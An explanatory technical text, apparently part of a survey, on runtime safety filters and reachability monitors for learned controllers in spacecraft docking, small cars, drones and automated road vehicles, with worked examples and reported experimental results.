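| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At speed 3 with α = 0.5, the filter brakes at 42% of full strength even if the controller commands coasting. With α = 5, the formula gives a limit of 4.8, which is above full throttle and so has no effect. At the edge of the safe set, both values of α require full braking. If the controller constantly commands full throttle at this distance, the filter begins to intervene at speed 1.66 with α = 0.5 and at 3.62 with α = 5. A switching filter that checks ten times a second does not intervene until speed 3.80.

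A small α therefore gives a smooth intervention but forbids many safe actions. A large α can be dangerous, because the condition applies to the rate of change at one instant, while a computer holds each action until its next update. At speed 3.9 with α = 20, the limit is 1.03, so the filter allows the tenth of a second of full throttle that made a crash unavoidable in the first section. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) analyses this error for a simple system whose controller sets the velocity directly. If α times the time step is at most 1, h can drop below zero only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the time step does.

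The action also has to affect h′ directly. The car's distance to the wall, −x₁, changes at the rate −x₂ whatever the pedals do at that moment. If h were this distance, the condition would not contain u and could not restrict it. The docking limits avoid this problem because they concern speed, which thrust changes immediately.

A trajectory-based filter can also correct actions. It simulates the backup controller from the current state and calculates how a small change in the current action would shift each predicted state. It then applies the barrier condition to the safety margins along the whole prediction. This calculation requires a backup controller that responds smoothly, so designers replace abrupt thrust limits with a gradual curve.

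### When no action is permitted

If a push or a model error takes the car to (−8, 5), h is −9. With α = 0.5, the filter requires u ≤ −1.45, but full braking gives only u = −1, so the quadratic program has no solution. Several safety conditions can also conflict even if the filter could satisfy each one alone.

A region-based correcting filter normally needs no backup controller, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend one for this case. The car's backup would brake fully and at least reduce the speed of the impact. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for robots, but replaces the proved h with a trained network. Its filter searches for a fixed number of steps for the nearest action that the network classifies as safe, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none.

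Correction suits the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own programs on a group of small robots. The operators do not check the submitted code. A filter based on control barrier functions prevents collisions while changing the robots' programmed behavior as little as possible.

### How the four filters compared

Dunlap and colleagues started the deputy 9.85 km from the chief and steered it with an aggressive conventional controller that ignored the speed limits. They report that all four filters kept the deputy safe. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

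| Check | Intervention | Computing time | Behaviour near a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region-based | Switching | 1.00 | Holds the deputy at the limit |
| Region-based | Correcting | 3.25 | Slows it before it reaches the limit |
| Trajectory-based | Switching | 11.31 | Switches rapidly back and forth |
| Trajectory-based | Correcting | 13.33 | Looks the same as region-based correction |

The type of check affected the amount of computation more than the type of intervention did, even though the trajectory-based filters predicted motion only 5 seconds ahead. In 5 seconds the thrusters can change the speed along each axis by at most 0.42 m/s, which is rarely enough to reach a parking orbit. These filters therefore tested whether the deputy would stay within its limits for that long, not whether it could complete a recovery. A horizon long enough to test recovery would have required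 considerably more computation.

The rapid switching in the third row is called chatter. The main controller accelerates towards the limit, the backup slows the deputy down, the check passes again, and the main controller accelerates again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make a ride unpleasant. Region-based switching avoided it here, probably because its backup applied just enough thrust to hold the deputy at the limit, which is nearly a correction, rather than steering for a parking orbit. If the deputy was about to break several limits at once, a fixed order of priority determined which one the backup enforced. A quadratic program can account for all of them together.

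A designer can suppress chatter by latching the backup, which means keeping it in control until a release condition is met. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular state or a human operator's approval. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its pull-up until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A longer latch interrupts the mission for longer, so Dunlap and colleagues suggest responding in stages. An unlatched filter handles ordinary corrections. If a fault occurs or an operator wants time to investigate, the spacecraft goes to a parking orbit and stays there. As a last resort, it enters a safe mode, pointing its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth.

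They recommend a region-based check wherever engineers can define the safe set. They recommend switching where processing power is scarce, and correction for real operations if the computer is powerful enough.

### Training with the filter on

A learned controller may adapt to its filter if the filter is active during training. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* because they distrusted earlier results. When they re-ran published comparisons under equal conditions, almost all the claimed advantages of safe learning methods disappeared. For example, some studies had given the unfiltered learner harder starting positions or had tuned only the settings of their own method.

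They trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, learning algorithm and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the deputy started at rest between 100 and 150 m away and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit rose half as steeply with distance as in the earlier study, to 0.41 m/s at 100 m. They compared five training methods:

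- no filter
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a speed limit
- a filter without a penalty
- a filter with a penalty for each intervention
- a filter whose action replaces the controller's own in the training data

After training, each controller ran 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. A controller depends on the filter if it does much worse without it.

One of the two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), almost never learned to dock. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values had been chosen for the other algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), so the docking results are weak evidence about SAC. The table shows PPO's results for two-dimensional docking. The last column gives the number of time steps per run on which the deputy, flying without the filter, broke a speed limit.

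| Filter in training | Penalty | Docked with filter | Docked without | Violations without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region-based, switching | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Region-based, switching | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Trajectory-based, switching | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Trajectory-based, switching | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Region-based, correcting | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Region-based, correcting | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
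| Trajectory-based, correcting | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Trajectory-based, correcting | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Most of these controllers had come to depend on the filter, though the docking rate alone doesn't always show this. Controllers trained with region-based switching and no penalty docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they exceeded the speed limit for about two-thirds of each run.

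The penalty for interventions often failed because it was too small. A controller lost 0.001 points per intervention and earned 1 for a successful docking, so it could fly fast, let the filter restrain it 200 times and lose only 0.2 points. It lost at least 0.1 points for each step in which it broke a speed limit.

This difference may explain why the penalty worked so well with region-based switching. Without a penalty in training, those controllers scored −22.5 with the filter on, whereas a good docking scores about 2. The gap matches the 242 interventions per run if each also brought a 0.1-point deduction for speeding, which suggests that the filter held the deputy slightly above the limit. If the same deduction applied during training, each intervention by this filter lowered the controller's score by about a hundred times the intended penalty.

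Hamilton and colleagues conclude that region-based switching is the best filter to train with. Their data also allow an estimate of how much of the difference between filters could be chance. For each of the four filters, they also trained a group of ten controllers with no filter and a penalty for violations. These groups should be equivalent, yet their docking rates without a filter ranged from 68% to 93%. All four groups averaged about one violation per run, while the dependent controllers had roughly 150, a difference far too large to be chance.

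Replacing the controller's action in the training data worked worst with PPO. Controllers trained this way docked in at most 3% of runs, and in the pendulum task, with the filter off, the pendulum fell after an average of 65 of 200 steps. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that these controllers explored too little. In three-dimensional docking, the trajectory-based correcting filter intervened at almost every step. Controllers that docked in 80% of runs without this filter docked in only 3% with it.

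Overall, training without a filter and penalising violations was the most reliable method. Where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions.

### Whether to filter during training

A robot that learns in the real world may need a filter from the start, because a single crash can destroy it or injure someone. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, so a filter there is worthwhile only if it improves the resulting controller.

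*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one. It leaves the best safe controller unaltered, so the learner can still find it. Filtering makes any other controller safe, so none can score higher than the best safe one. In experiments with a simulated car, a filter that simulated the backup prevented every violation during training. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a walled square, the car also learned faster and scored higher than without a filter.

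The theorem assumes the same filter stays on after training and does not cover how quickly the controller learns. It also does not apply to a filter that alters safe actions, such as the correcting filter with α = 0.5, which braked a car that could safely have coasted.

Other experiments favour filtering. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter sped up the training of a drifting car and corrected it less as training progressed. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that also set the wait before their next update. Longer waits save communication. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so the penalty may account for part of the effect. Könighofer and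 colleagues observe that filtering can improve performance when the safety rule and the task favour the same behaviour.

The main argument against filtering is that a controller may not learn to avoid unsafe actions if it never experiences their consequences. Yang and colleagues add that a filter can restrict exploration so much that a complex robot misses efficient ways of moving. During training, they combine the filter with a reward for actions that already satisfy the barrier condition. They then remove the filter, because a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy sensors. A humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Without the filter, no check remains to stop unsafe actions that training failed to eliminate.

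If the filter will stay on during operation, it makes sense to train with it, because a controller trained without it may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which leads to chatter. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and operation so that the controller learns to choose manoeuvres that need no override. *FAITH* also trains through the filter and leaves safety out of the controller's reward.

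There is little reason to expect such a controller to be safe on its own, so a fault in the filter can lead directly to an accident. Running the controller in a simulator with the filter off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, shows how much of its safety comes from the filter.

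## Small cars and drones: computing reachable sets while moving

The trajectory-based docking filters followed one predicted path per check, which is not enough if wind, tyre slip or an unknown command can change the motion. The monitor then has to compute an over-approximation of the reachable set during operation, as Lin and colleagues' monitor did for a simulated racing car. Small cars and drones may update their commands 20 to 100 times a second, which leaves 10 to 50 milliseconds for each computation.

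### What a delay costs

Suppose the braking car is in state (−8, 3), which means it is 8 units from the wall and approaching at speed 3. The learned controller may apply any acceleration between −1 and 1 for the next 0.5 s, so the speed will then be between 2.5 and 3.5. At constant speed the car would cover 1.5 units, and the acceleration changes this by at most 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so the position will be between −6.625 and −6.375. These two ranges form a box that contains every state the car can be in after 0.5 s.

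The monitor needs the lowest value of h = −2x₁ − x₂² in the box, which occurs at the corner (−6.375, 3.5), where the car is closest to the wall and moving fastest. At that corner h = 12.75 − 12.25 = 0.5, so the car can still stop from any state in the box. Since h never rises while the car approaches the wall, it is also positive throughout the half second. The monitor can therefore let the learned controller drive for this period, whichever acceleration the controller chooses.

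With a period of 1 s, the worst corner is (−4.5, 4), where h = 9 − 16 = −7, so the monitor has to refuse. The longest period it could allow from the current state is about 0.535 s. At 8 units from the wall, it can leave the learned controller free to choose at speeds up to 3.80 with a period of 0.1 s, 3.06 with 0.5 s and 2.24 with 1 s.

Slow computation has the same effect. If the monitor takes 0.5 s to finish a check and the learned controller acts freely in the meantime, a check of the following half second has to cover a full second of motion. A precise but slow method can therefore restrict the controller more than a crude but fast one.

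### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest method, interval bounds, stores a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, which together define a box. At each time step, a program replaces every variable in the equations of motion with its range and calculates the range of each rate of change. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say this takes about twice as much computation as simulating a single path. They also keep the box smaller by calculating the rates of change only on each face, since a path can leave the box only through a face.

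Interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances of a variable as unrelated. If x lies between 0 and 1, the computed range for x − x is −1 to 1. A box also cannot represent a link between two variables. If the braking car holds one acceleration for 0.5 s, its possible end states lie on a straight line from (−6.625, 2.5) to (−6.375, 3.5). The smallest box around that line also contains (−6.375, 2.5), which the car cannot reach by holding one acceleration. Such errors can compound when each step starts from the previous step's box. If the motion rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

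A zonotope can represent links between variables. It has a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point you can reach by multiplying each generator by its own number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. For the car that holds one acceleration, the centre is (−6.5, 3) and the only generator is (0.125, 0.5), which gives exactly the line of possible end states. If the equations are linear, each step multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, so a rotation adds no error. Each step can also add generators for new disturbances. With k generators and n variables, a program stores (k + 1)·n numbers. To limit k, it regularly replaces several generators with fewer, larger ones, which enlarges the set. For nonlinear equations, it uses a linear approximation and adds generators to cover the error, which grows with the size of the set.

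Mixed monotonicity produces a box from one simulation of a system with twice as many variables, half of them lower limits and half upper limits. Engineers first separate the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it. In the cruise control model, a higher closing speed v makes the gap shrink faster, so the lower limit of the gap depends on the upper limit of v:

gap_low′ = −v_high and gap_high′ = −v_low

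Suppose the gap is 20 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the car may brake at up to 5 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After 0.5 s, the gap is between 14.75 m and 15.625 m. Both limits are exact because each variable affects another in only one direction. When a variable can push another either up or down, separating the two effects usually overestimates the range. In either case, the result is a box, with an independent range for each variable, so it ignores links between them.

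### Why a collision-free horizon is not enough

A monitor can intervene too late if it checks only that the learned controller's reachable set avoids unsafe states for a fixed time. For the braking car, suppose the monitor checks every 0.5 s that the car cannot hit the wall within the next 0.5 s. The learned controller starts at (−8, 3.9) and always applies full throttle. The monitor lets it continue at (−8, 3.9), (−5.925, 4.4) and (−3.6, 4.9), and intervenes at (−1.025, 5.4). The backup then needs 14.58 units to stop but has 1.025, so the car hits the wall at a speed of about 5.2. Braking could no longer prevent the collision after the first 0.5 s, when h was −7.51.

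A longer horizon only raises the speed above which the rule can fail. The rule can accept a state with no safe way out at any speed above 1.2 when the horizon is 0.5 s, and at any speed above 4.8 when it is 2 s.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-state example to show how a check that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to prevent a violation. The backup controller can keep the system in the starting state forever. The learned controller moves it to a second state, which is not itself unsafe, but from which both controllers lead to the third, unsafe state. A check that looks one step ahead allows this move. Longer fixed horizons fail in the same way if enough states are added between the second and the third. Miller and colleagues also found realistic cases of this failure in simulations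 of vehicles and aircraft that followed a leader.

The repair requires a safe set R for the backup controller, which Miller and colleagues call a recoverable set. For the braking car, it is the region h ≥ 0. The monitor may give the learned controller the next period only if

- every state the system can reach during the period satisfies the constraints, and
- every state it can be in at the end of the period lies in R.

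Suppose a period begins in R. If the monitor passes the learned controller, the test ensures that the period also ends in R. If the monitor rejects it, the backup keeps the system in R. Either way, the next period begins in R, so by induction a system that starts in R is safe for as long as it runs.

If engineers have no formula for R, the monitor can use a trajectory-based check that computes the backup's whole reachable set instead of simulating a single recovery.

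The rule can be stricter than necessary. If the learned controller would always return from the second state to the first, it could safely run forever, but the rule never lets it leave the first state. Miller and colleagues therefore trained a switching policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unsafe states large enough that the best policy is safe whenever a safe one exists. The trained policy often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the fixed-horizon checks did, and it was safe in all their tests. But the theorem covers only the best policy, which training may not find. A switching policy can also rely on the untrusted controller to get out of danger, so retraining that controller could make the switching policy unsafe.

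### Two drones sent to the same point

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) tested a filter of this kind on two 700-gram quadrotors flying in one vertical plane. Eight variables describe the pair: the roll angle and two velocities of each drone, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them. The backup controller acts like a set of springs and dampers that brings the drones to rest 1 m apart both horizontally and vertically. The backup set is a small region around this arrangement.

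At each update, the filter uses mixed monotonicity to compute boxes that bound where the backup could take the drones over the next second, and looks for a moment when the whole box lies inside the backup set. The function h that describes this set is shaped so that its lowest value over any box is at a corner. The filter therefore has to evaluate h only at the corners, but a box in eight dimensions has 2⁸ = 256 of them, and each further variable doubles the number. To save time, the filter checks only nine moments, most of them close to the one that gave the best result at the previous update.

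Like the correcting filters for docking, this filter adjusts the proposed command with a quadratic program, and it uses the backup only when the program has no solution. Its control barrier function takes the lowest corner value at each moment and returns the highest of these.

The computers on board the drones usually needed 2.5 to 3 milliseconds for all of this. That would allow about 250 updates a second, though Llanes and colleagues flew with 100. They then had a deliberately unsafe controller order both drones to the same point. The drones approached it but kept a safe distance from each other. The controller was not learned, but the guarantee would be the same if it were.

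A more serious limitation is that the filter allowed for very little disturbance. It assumed that unmodelled acceleration would be at most 0.0001 m/s² vertically and even less horizontally. Over one second, the vertical limit moves a drone by 0.05 millimetres, so the reachable sets were barely wider than a single simulated path. The experiment shows that the computation is fast enough, but not that the filter can handle a gust.

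The algorithm published for this flight also tests only whether the recovery ends in the backup set. An earlier version in *Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems* (2021) had 64 more constraints to keep the reachable set away from unsafe states during the recovery. It used ten variables and a horizon of 5 s. In tests with simulated physics, a small onboard computer took 4.7 to 5.6 milliseconds to compute the reachable sets and less than 1 millisecond to solve the quadratic program.

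### Racing cars with a 25-millisecond budget

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, protected a one-tenth-scale car driving around a track. They tested four learned controllers that chose only the steering angle while the speed stayed constant. Two had learned by imitating a conventional controller and two by reinforcement learning. None had encountered obstacles in training.

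The monitor assumes that the car holds its current command for 1 s and encloses the resulting motion in a chain of boxes. It uses an algorithm from *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) that quickly computes a rough answer and refines it while time remains. The first round covers the full 1 s with 10 boxes. Each further round halves the time step, which doubles the number of boxes and makes them fit the motion more closely. If a box touches an obstacle or a wall, the program starts a finer round to check whether the contact was only due to over-approximation. The program can use 25 ms of each 50 ms control period. An unfinished round can't be used to show that the car is safe, so the program doesn't start a round that is predicted to exceed this limit.

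If the contact remains, a backup controller steers towards the widest gap. The learned controller gets control back only after 25 safe checks in a row (1.25 s), which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

In simulation, Musau and colleagues placed six traffic cones at random positions on the track. The table shows how much of the time the learned controller was in control.

| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
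| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, camera | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Imitation, laser scanner | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Reinforcement, soft actor-critic | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Reinforcement, random search | 67% | 46% | 27% |

A faster car covers more ground in a second, so its boxes touch something more often. The controllers had also trained at 1 m/s.

The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, some with cones and some without. Of these collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the imitation controllers, and Musau and colleagues report that a longer horizon eliminated them. They had chosen the original 1 s horizon for the real car, which needed less time to stop than the simulated one.

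The real car completed 80 runs without a collision. With a time limit of 25 milliseconds, the check took about 10 on average and missed at most 0.07% of its deadlines. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, it missed up to 1.7%. The track had no obstacles, but it was mostly less than a metre wide, so the boxes often touched a wall. The learned controllers drove the car only 9% to 26% of the time, so these runs mainly tested the backup.

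Nobody has proved that this backup can recover when it takes over. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can enter states from which every path leads to a collision. But the check does prove that if a command passes and the next check fails 50 milliseconds later, the car could keep following the old command and stay clear of obstacles for another 0.95 seconds.

### Keeping the last plan that passed

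Black-box Simplex extends this idea to plans that are safe forever. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the ordinary Simplex architecture needs a backup controller proved safe, and proving this is difficult for nonlinear systems. The paper's monitor instead checks each recovery plan as it arrives, so the backup can be a neural network too.

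The monitor always stores one sequence of commands that it has proved permanently safe. This means that the system satisfies the constraints while it executes the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. Each period has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that begins with this command.
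3. The monitor checks the sequence by simulation, or by computing reachable sets if the model includes disturbances. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the braking car is at (−8, 3) with a period of 0.5 s, and the learned controller proposes full throttle. The backup adds seven periods of full braking, then keeps the car still. The car would reach (−6.375, 3.5) and stop 0.25 units before the wall, so the monitor stores the plan and the car accelerates. If the learned controller proposes full throttle again, the car would reach (−4.5, 4) and need 8 units to stop. The monitor rejects this plan, and the car starts braking as the stored plan specifies.

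The proof is again by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe now, then after one command runs, the rest of it is permanently safe in the next state, and the monitor replaces it only with another sequence that passes the same test. Safety depends on the monitor, the model and a safe first sequence, but not on either controller. In their comparison of methods, Miller and colleagues also list the condition that the backup must be able to recover from every state that is not yet unsafe, but the theorem doesn't need it.

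A slow computation does no harm either, because the monitor abandons any check that runs out of time and the system follows the stored sequence. Late checks therefore make the system more cautious, whereas in the racing car a missed deadline delays the intervention.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a group of robots and on F-16s whose collision avoidance relied on imperfect neural networks. In one test, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. Two collided when they used the networks alone, but with the monitor all 15 crossed in a roundabout-like pattern, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

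Each plan must still end somewhere safe, which for a group of aircraft can be non-intersecting circles. A stored sequence cannot react to disturbances, so its reachable set tends to widen with every step. The drones' backup continually corrects its course, which can keep its reachable set small.

### Bounding the network's own output

These monitors don't use information about how the learned controller works, so when they predict beyond its current command they have to allow for any command. Other monitors use the network's weights to calculate which commands it can give, which can allow longer periods. From (−8, 3), the braking car's monitor had to reject a period of 1 s because the controller might accelerate fully. If the calculation showed that the network would brake with at least a fifth of full strength, the worst corner would be (−5.1, 2.8), where h = 2.36, and the monitor could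 accept the period.

*Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) calculates such limits with two copies of the network, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. The method resembles mixed monotonicity. For the lower limit, each positive weight multiplies the lower limit of its input and each negative weight multiplies the upper limit. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its lower limit is 2·1 − 3·1 = −1 and its upper limit is 2·2 − 3·0 = 4.

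These limits feed into an interval observer, a program that keeps lower and upper limits for every state variable, including those no sensor measures. It advances the limits with the equations of motion and corrects them with each new measurement, so errors need not build up as they do in a long prediction. In a simulated cruise control system, the true positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars always stayed within the limits.

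The limits from the two copies are loose because they are computed as if the units in a layer were unrelated. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) computes the tightest possible limits with an exact optimisation program. For a small cruise control network with 10 units per hidden layer, this took 6 milliseconds on average, within the 100-millisecond control period. With the tighter limits, the monitor also detected an accelerator fault that it missed with the looser ones. An exact program can take far longer on a large network, whereas the two copies need only about twice as much computation as running the network itself.

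An interval observer estimates where the system may be now or one step ahead, but not whether a backup could still recover. Lan and colleagues treat safety as undefined when the limits extend beyond the safe range, because the system may be in real danger or the limits may just be loose. Neither of these monitors includes an intervention, but they could supply the set of possible current states from which another monitor starts its prediction.

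### A thousand reachable sets at once

Graphics processors can now compute many reachable sets in parallel. Gould and colleagues use this for planning rather than monitoring a separate controller. Their program generates 1,024 random command sequences, computes interval bounds for each over the next 0.6 s, discards those that might take the car off the track, and picks the best remaining sequence. On a desktop computer it does this nearly 60 times a second, using a six-variable model that includes tyre slip. A palm-sized car controlled this way drove more than 35 laps in a row without a collision.

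A simulation compared the planner that used reachable sets with a version that followed only one path per sequence and ignored disturbances. Each planner made 540 attempts to drive three laps. The planner with reachable sets finished 504 times and crashed 26 times, while the other finished 44 times and crashed 141 times. The abstract claims a 99% reduction in safety violations, but this excludes 25 crashes from starting positions so close to the edge that probably nothing could have prevented them. Including them, the reduction is 82%.

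A Hamilton-Jacobi planner drove 6% faster on a simpler car model with three variables, but its safe set took over 38 hours to compute in advance. For the six-variable model, the computation took more than 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the car crashed before completing three laps. Instead of using a grid, *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trained one network on 20 racetracks and used it as a filter on a small real car. Without the filter, the car's controller had three collisions in its first lap. As with DeepReach, nobody has proved the resulting safe set correct.

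The online planner's guarantee also has a gap. To save time, the planner checks only the four corners of each box's position range against the track edges, a shortcut that Gould and colleagues support with experiments but not a proof. It also has no backup controller and no recoverable set, so a sequence that is safe for 0.6 s can end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. They suspect that this caused the one crash that did not begin at the edge of the track, and suggest adding a backup for when no sequence passes the check.

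## Automated cars: checking planned motion against everything other drivers may legally do

The small cars and drones mostly had to allow for uncertainty about their own motion. On a public road, the larger uncertainty is what other road users will do, since any of them may brake, turn or change lanes. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) proposed computing, while the car is driving, every position that it and other road users could occupy. If the car's positions never overlap with anyone else's, the planned motion is safe. They tried this on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich later developed the idea into a safety filter that can supervise any motion planner, including a learned one.

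The car has to check its planned motion during the drive because there are too many traffic situations to check beforehand. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, uses 63 numbers to describe a scene with ten other road users and five lanes. If each number could take only 20 values, there would be 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², scenes.

### Predicting every legal movement

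For each road user, a program computes an occupancy set, which contains every point on the road that this road user might cover at a given time. It is a reachable set reduced to positions on the map. The prediction starts from the measured position and speed, allows for measurement errors, and assumes that a vehicle

- accelerates and brakes no harder than a stated limit,
- does not drive backwards,
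- stops accelerating at a stated top speed, and
- changes only into lanes with the same direction of travel.

If a driver breaks one of these rules, the program drops that assumption for that driver alone, and the driver's occupancy set grows.

The sets grow quickly even when everyone obeys the rules. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and keeps to a limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). After 1 second it will have moved between 7.5 and 12.4 m. After 2 seconds the range is 10 to 26.3 m, and after 3 seconds it is 10 to 40.2 m. If the driver may also change lanes, the set soon covers a long stretch of both lanes.

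A motion planner usually plans several seconds ahead and assumes that other drivers will do what is most likely, such as keeping their speed. If the monitor checked the whole plan against every movement those drivers could legally make, it would reject many plans that would have turned out well.

### The last moment to abandon a plan

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore let the car follow its plan as long as it can still safely abandon that plan. They call the last such moment the time-to-react. The monitor attaches a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment. This trajectory is an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all the occupancy sets and ends in a state where the car can remain safe forever, such as stopped in a suitable place.

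To find the time-to-react, the monitor uses the set of states from which the car can still escape, called the invariably safe set. It is a safe set in the sense of the first section, except that it changes as the traffic moves. Finding the exact set during a drive requires too much computation, so Pek and Althoff use an under-approximation made of two simpler sets.

One contains the states in which the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision by braking, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The car needs a gap of

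v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + v·δ

where v is the car's speed, a its braking strength and δ its reaction time, and v_b and a_b are the speed and braking strength of the vehicle ahead. Like the acceleration test for cruise control, the formula compares stopping distances. It holds if the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. Otherwise the two may come closest while both are still moving, and a different formula applies.

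The other set contains the states from which the car can avoid the vehicle ahead by swerving into the next lane. If the car has to move sideways by a distance d and can accelerate sideways at a_d, this takes

t = √(2d/a_d) + δ

The gap must be at least v·t minus the distance that the vehicle ahead covers in that time while braking.

Suppose the car is travelling at 13 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 60 m away. With the values from the BMW tests described below, it can brake at 4 m/s², accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s² and react in 0.3 s, and the next lane is 3.5 m away. The car needs 25.0 m to stop, so it can continue for 2.7 s before it must begin to react and brake. It needs 16.1 m to swerve, so it can continue for 3.4 s before it must begin to react and swerve. Below about 7.5 m/s, it can wait longer to brake than to swerve.

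Once the monitor has the time-to-react, an optimisation program plans the fail-safe trajectory, using braking alone if that is enough and a swerve otherwise. Steering and braking share the tyres' limited grip, so the program reserves what the swerve needs and limits braking to the rest. The safe-distance formula contains v², which the program cannot handle directly, so Pek and Althoff replace the curve with straight segments that never fall below it. As a result, the car may keep slightly more distance than necessary, but never less.

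If the program finds a fail-safe trajectory, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory stored as its continuation. Otherwise, the car keeps following the last combination of intended and fail-safe trajectories that passed, as in Black-box Simplex. The same proof by induction applies, starting from a car at a standstill. The old plan remains valid because it already allowed for every legal movement by other drivers, even an unlikely one.

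As with other safety filters, the planner does not need to be certified. Pek and colleagues note that prototypes of the safety modules have only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for tools to check them against a specification. They also store the current fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory, so that the car still has a plan if the computer running the monitor fails.

The guarantee holds only if the car follows its plan closely. Pek and Althoff mention ways to allow for deviations, such as enlarging the obstacles by a safety margin, but do not develop them in the 2021 paper.

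### Legal safety

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the guaranteed property legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car can still be in a collision, but the record of the check should then show that someone else broke a rule.

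This leaves out some common accidents. When the car brakes in its own lane, the monitor does not account for vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A tailgating driver can therefore hit the car during a fail-safe manoeuvre. A driver who cuts in too closely can also cause a collision. The monitor drops a rule once someone has visibly broken it, but by then a collision may be unavoidable. Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm* reports the scientists' warning that the method works only if human drivers drive legally.

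Whether the filter protects a pedestrian can depend on which rules the prediction assumes pedestrians follow. By default, it assumes that they do not cross in front of a passing car. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) applied the filter to a recording in which a man looking at his phone suddenly walked into the road. The filter stopped the car from hitting him, but only because Pek had lifted the ban on crossing for this pedestrian in advance. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. Safety would then depend on that module recognising inattentive pedestrians, which the proof does not cover.

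The property also does not cover whether the car reaches its destination. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint. Monitors that checked only for physical danger detected none of these faults. A monitor that also checked whether the car could still complete its route raised the success rate from about 44% to 73%.

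Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, is a better-known approach based on traffic rules. It prescribes safe distances ahead and to the side, and how the car should brake when a distance becomes too short. RSS is close to a region-based check, since the car compares its current situation with a formula. The Munich method also uses a safe distance, but it checks a complete planned path against the occupancy sets and has an escape route ready before it approves the path.

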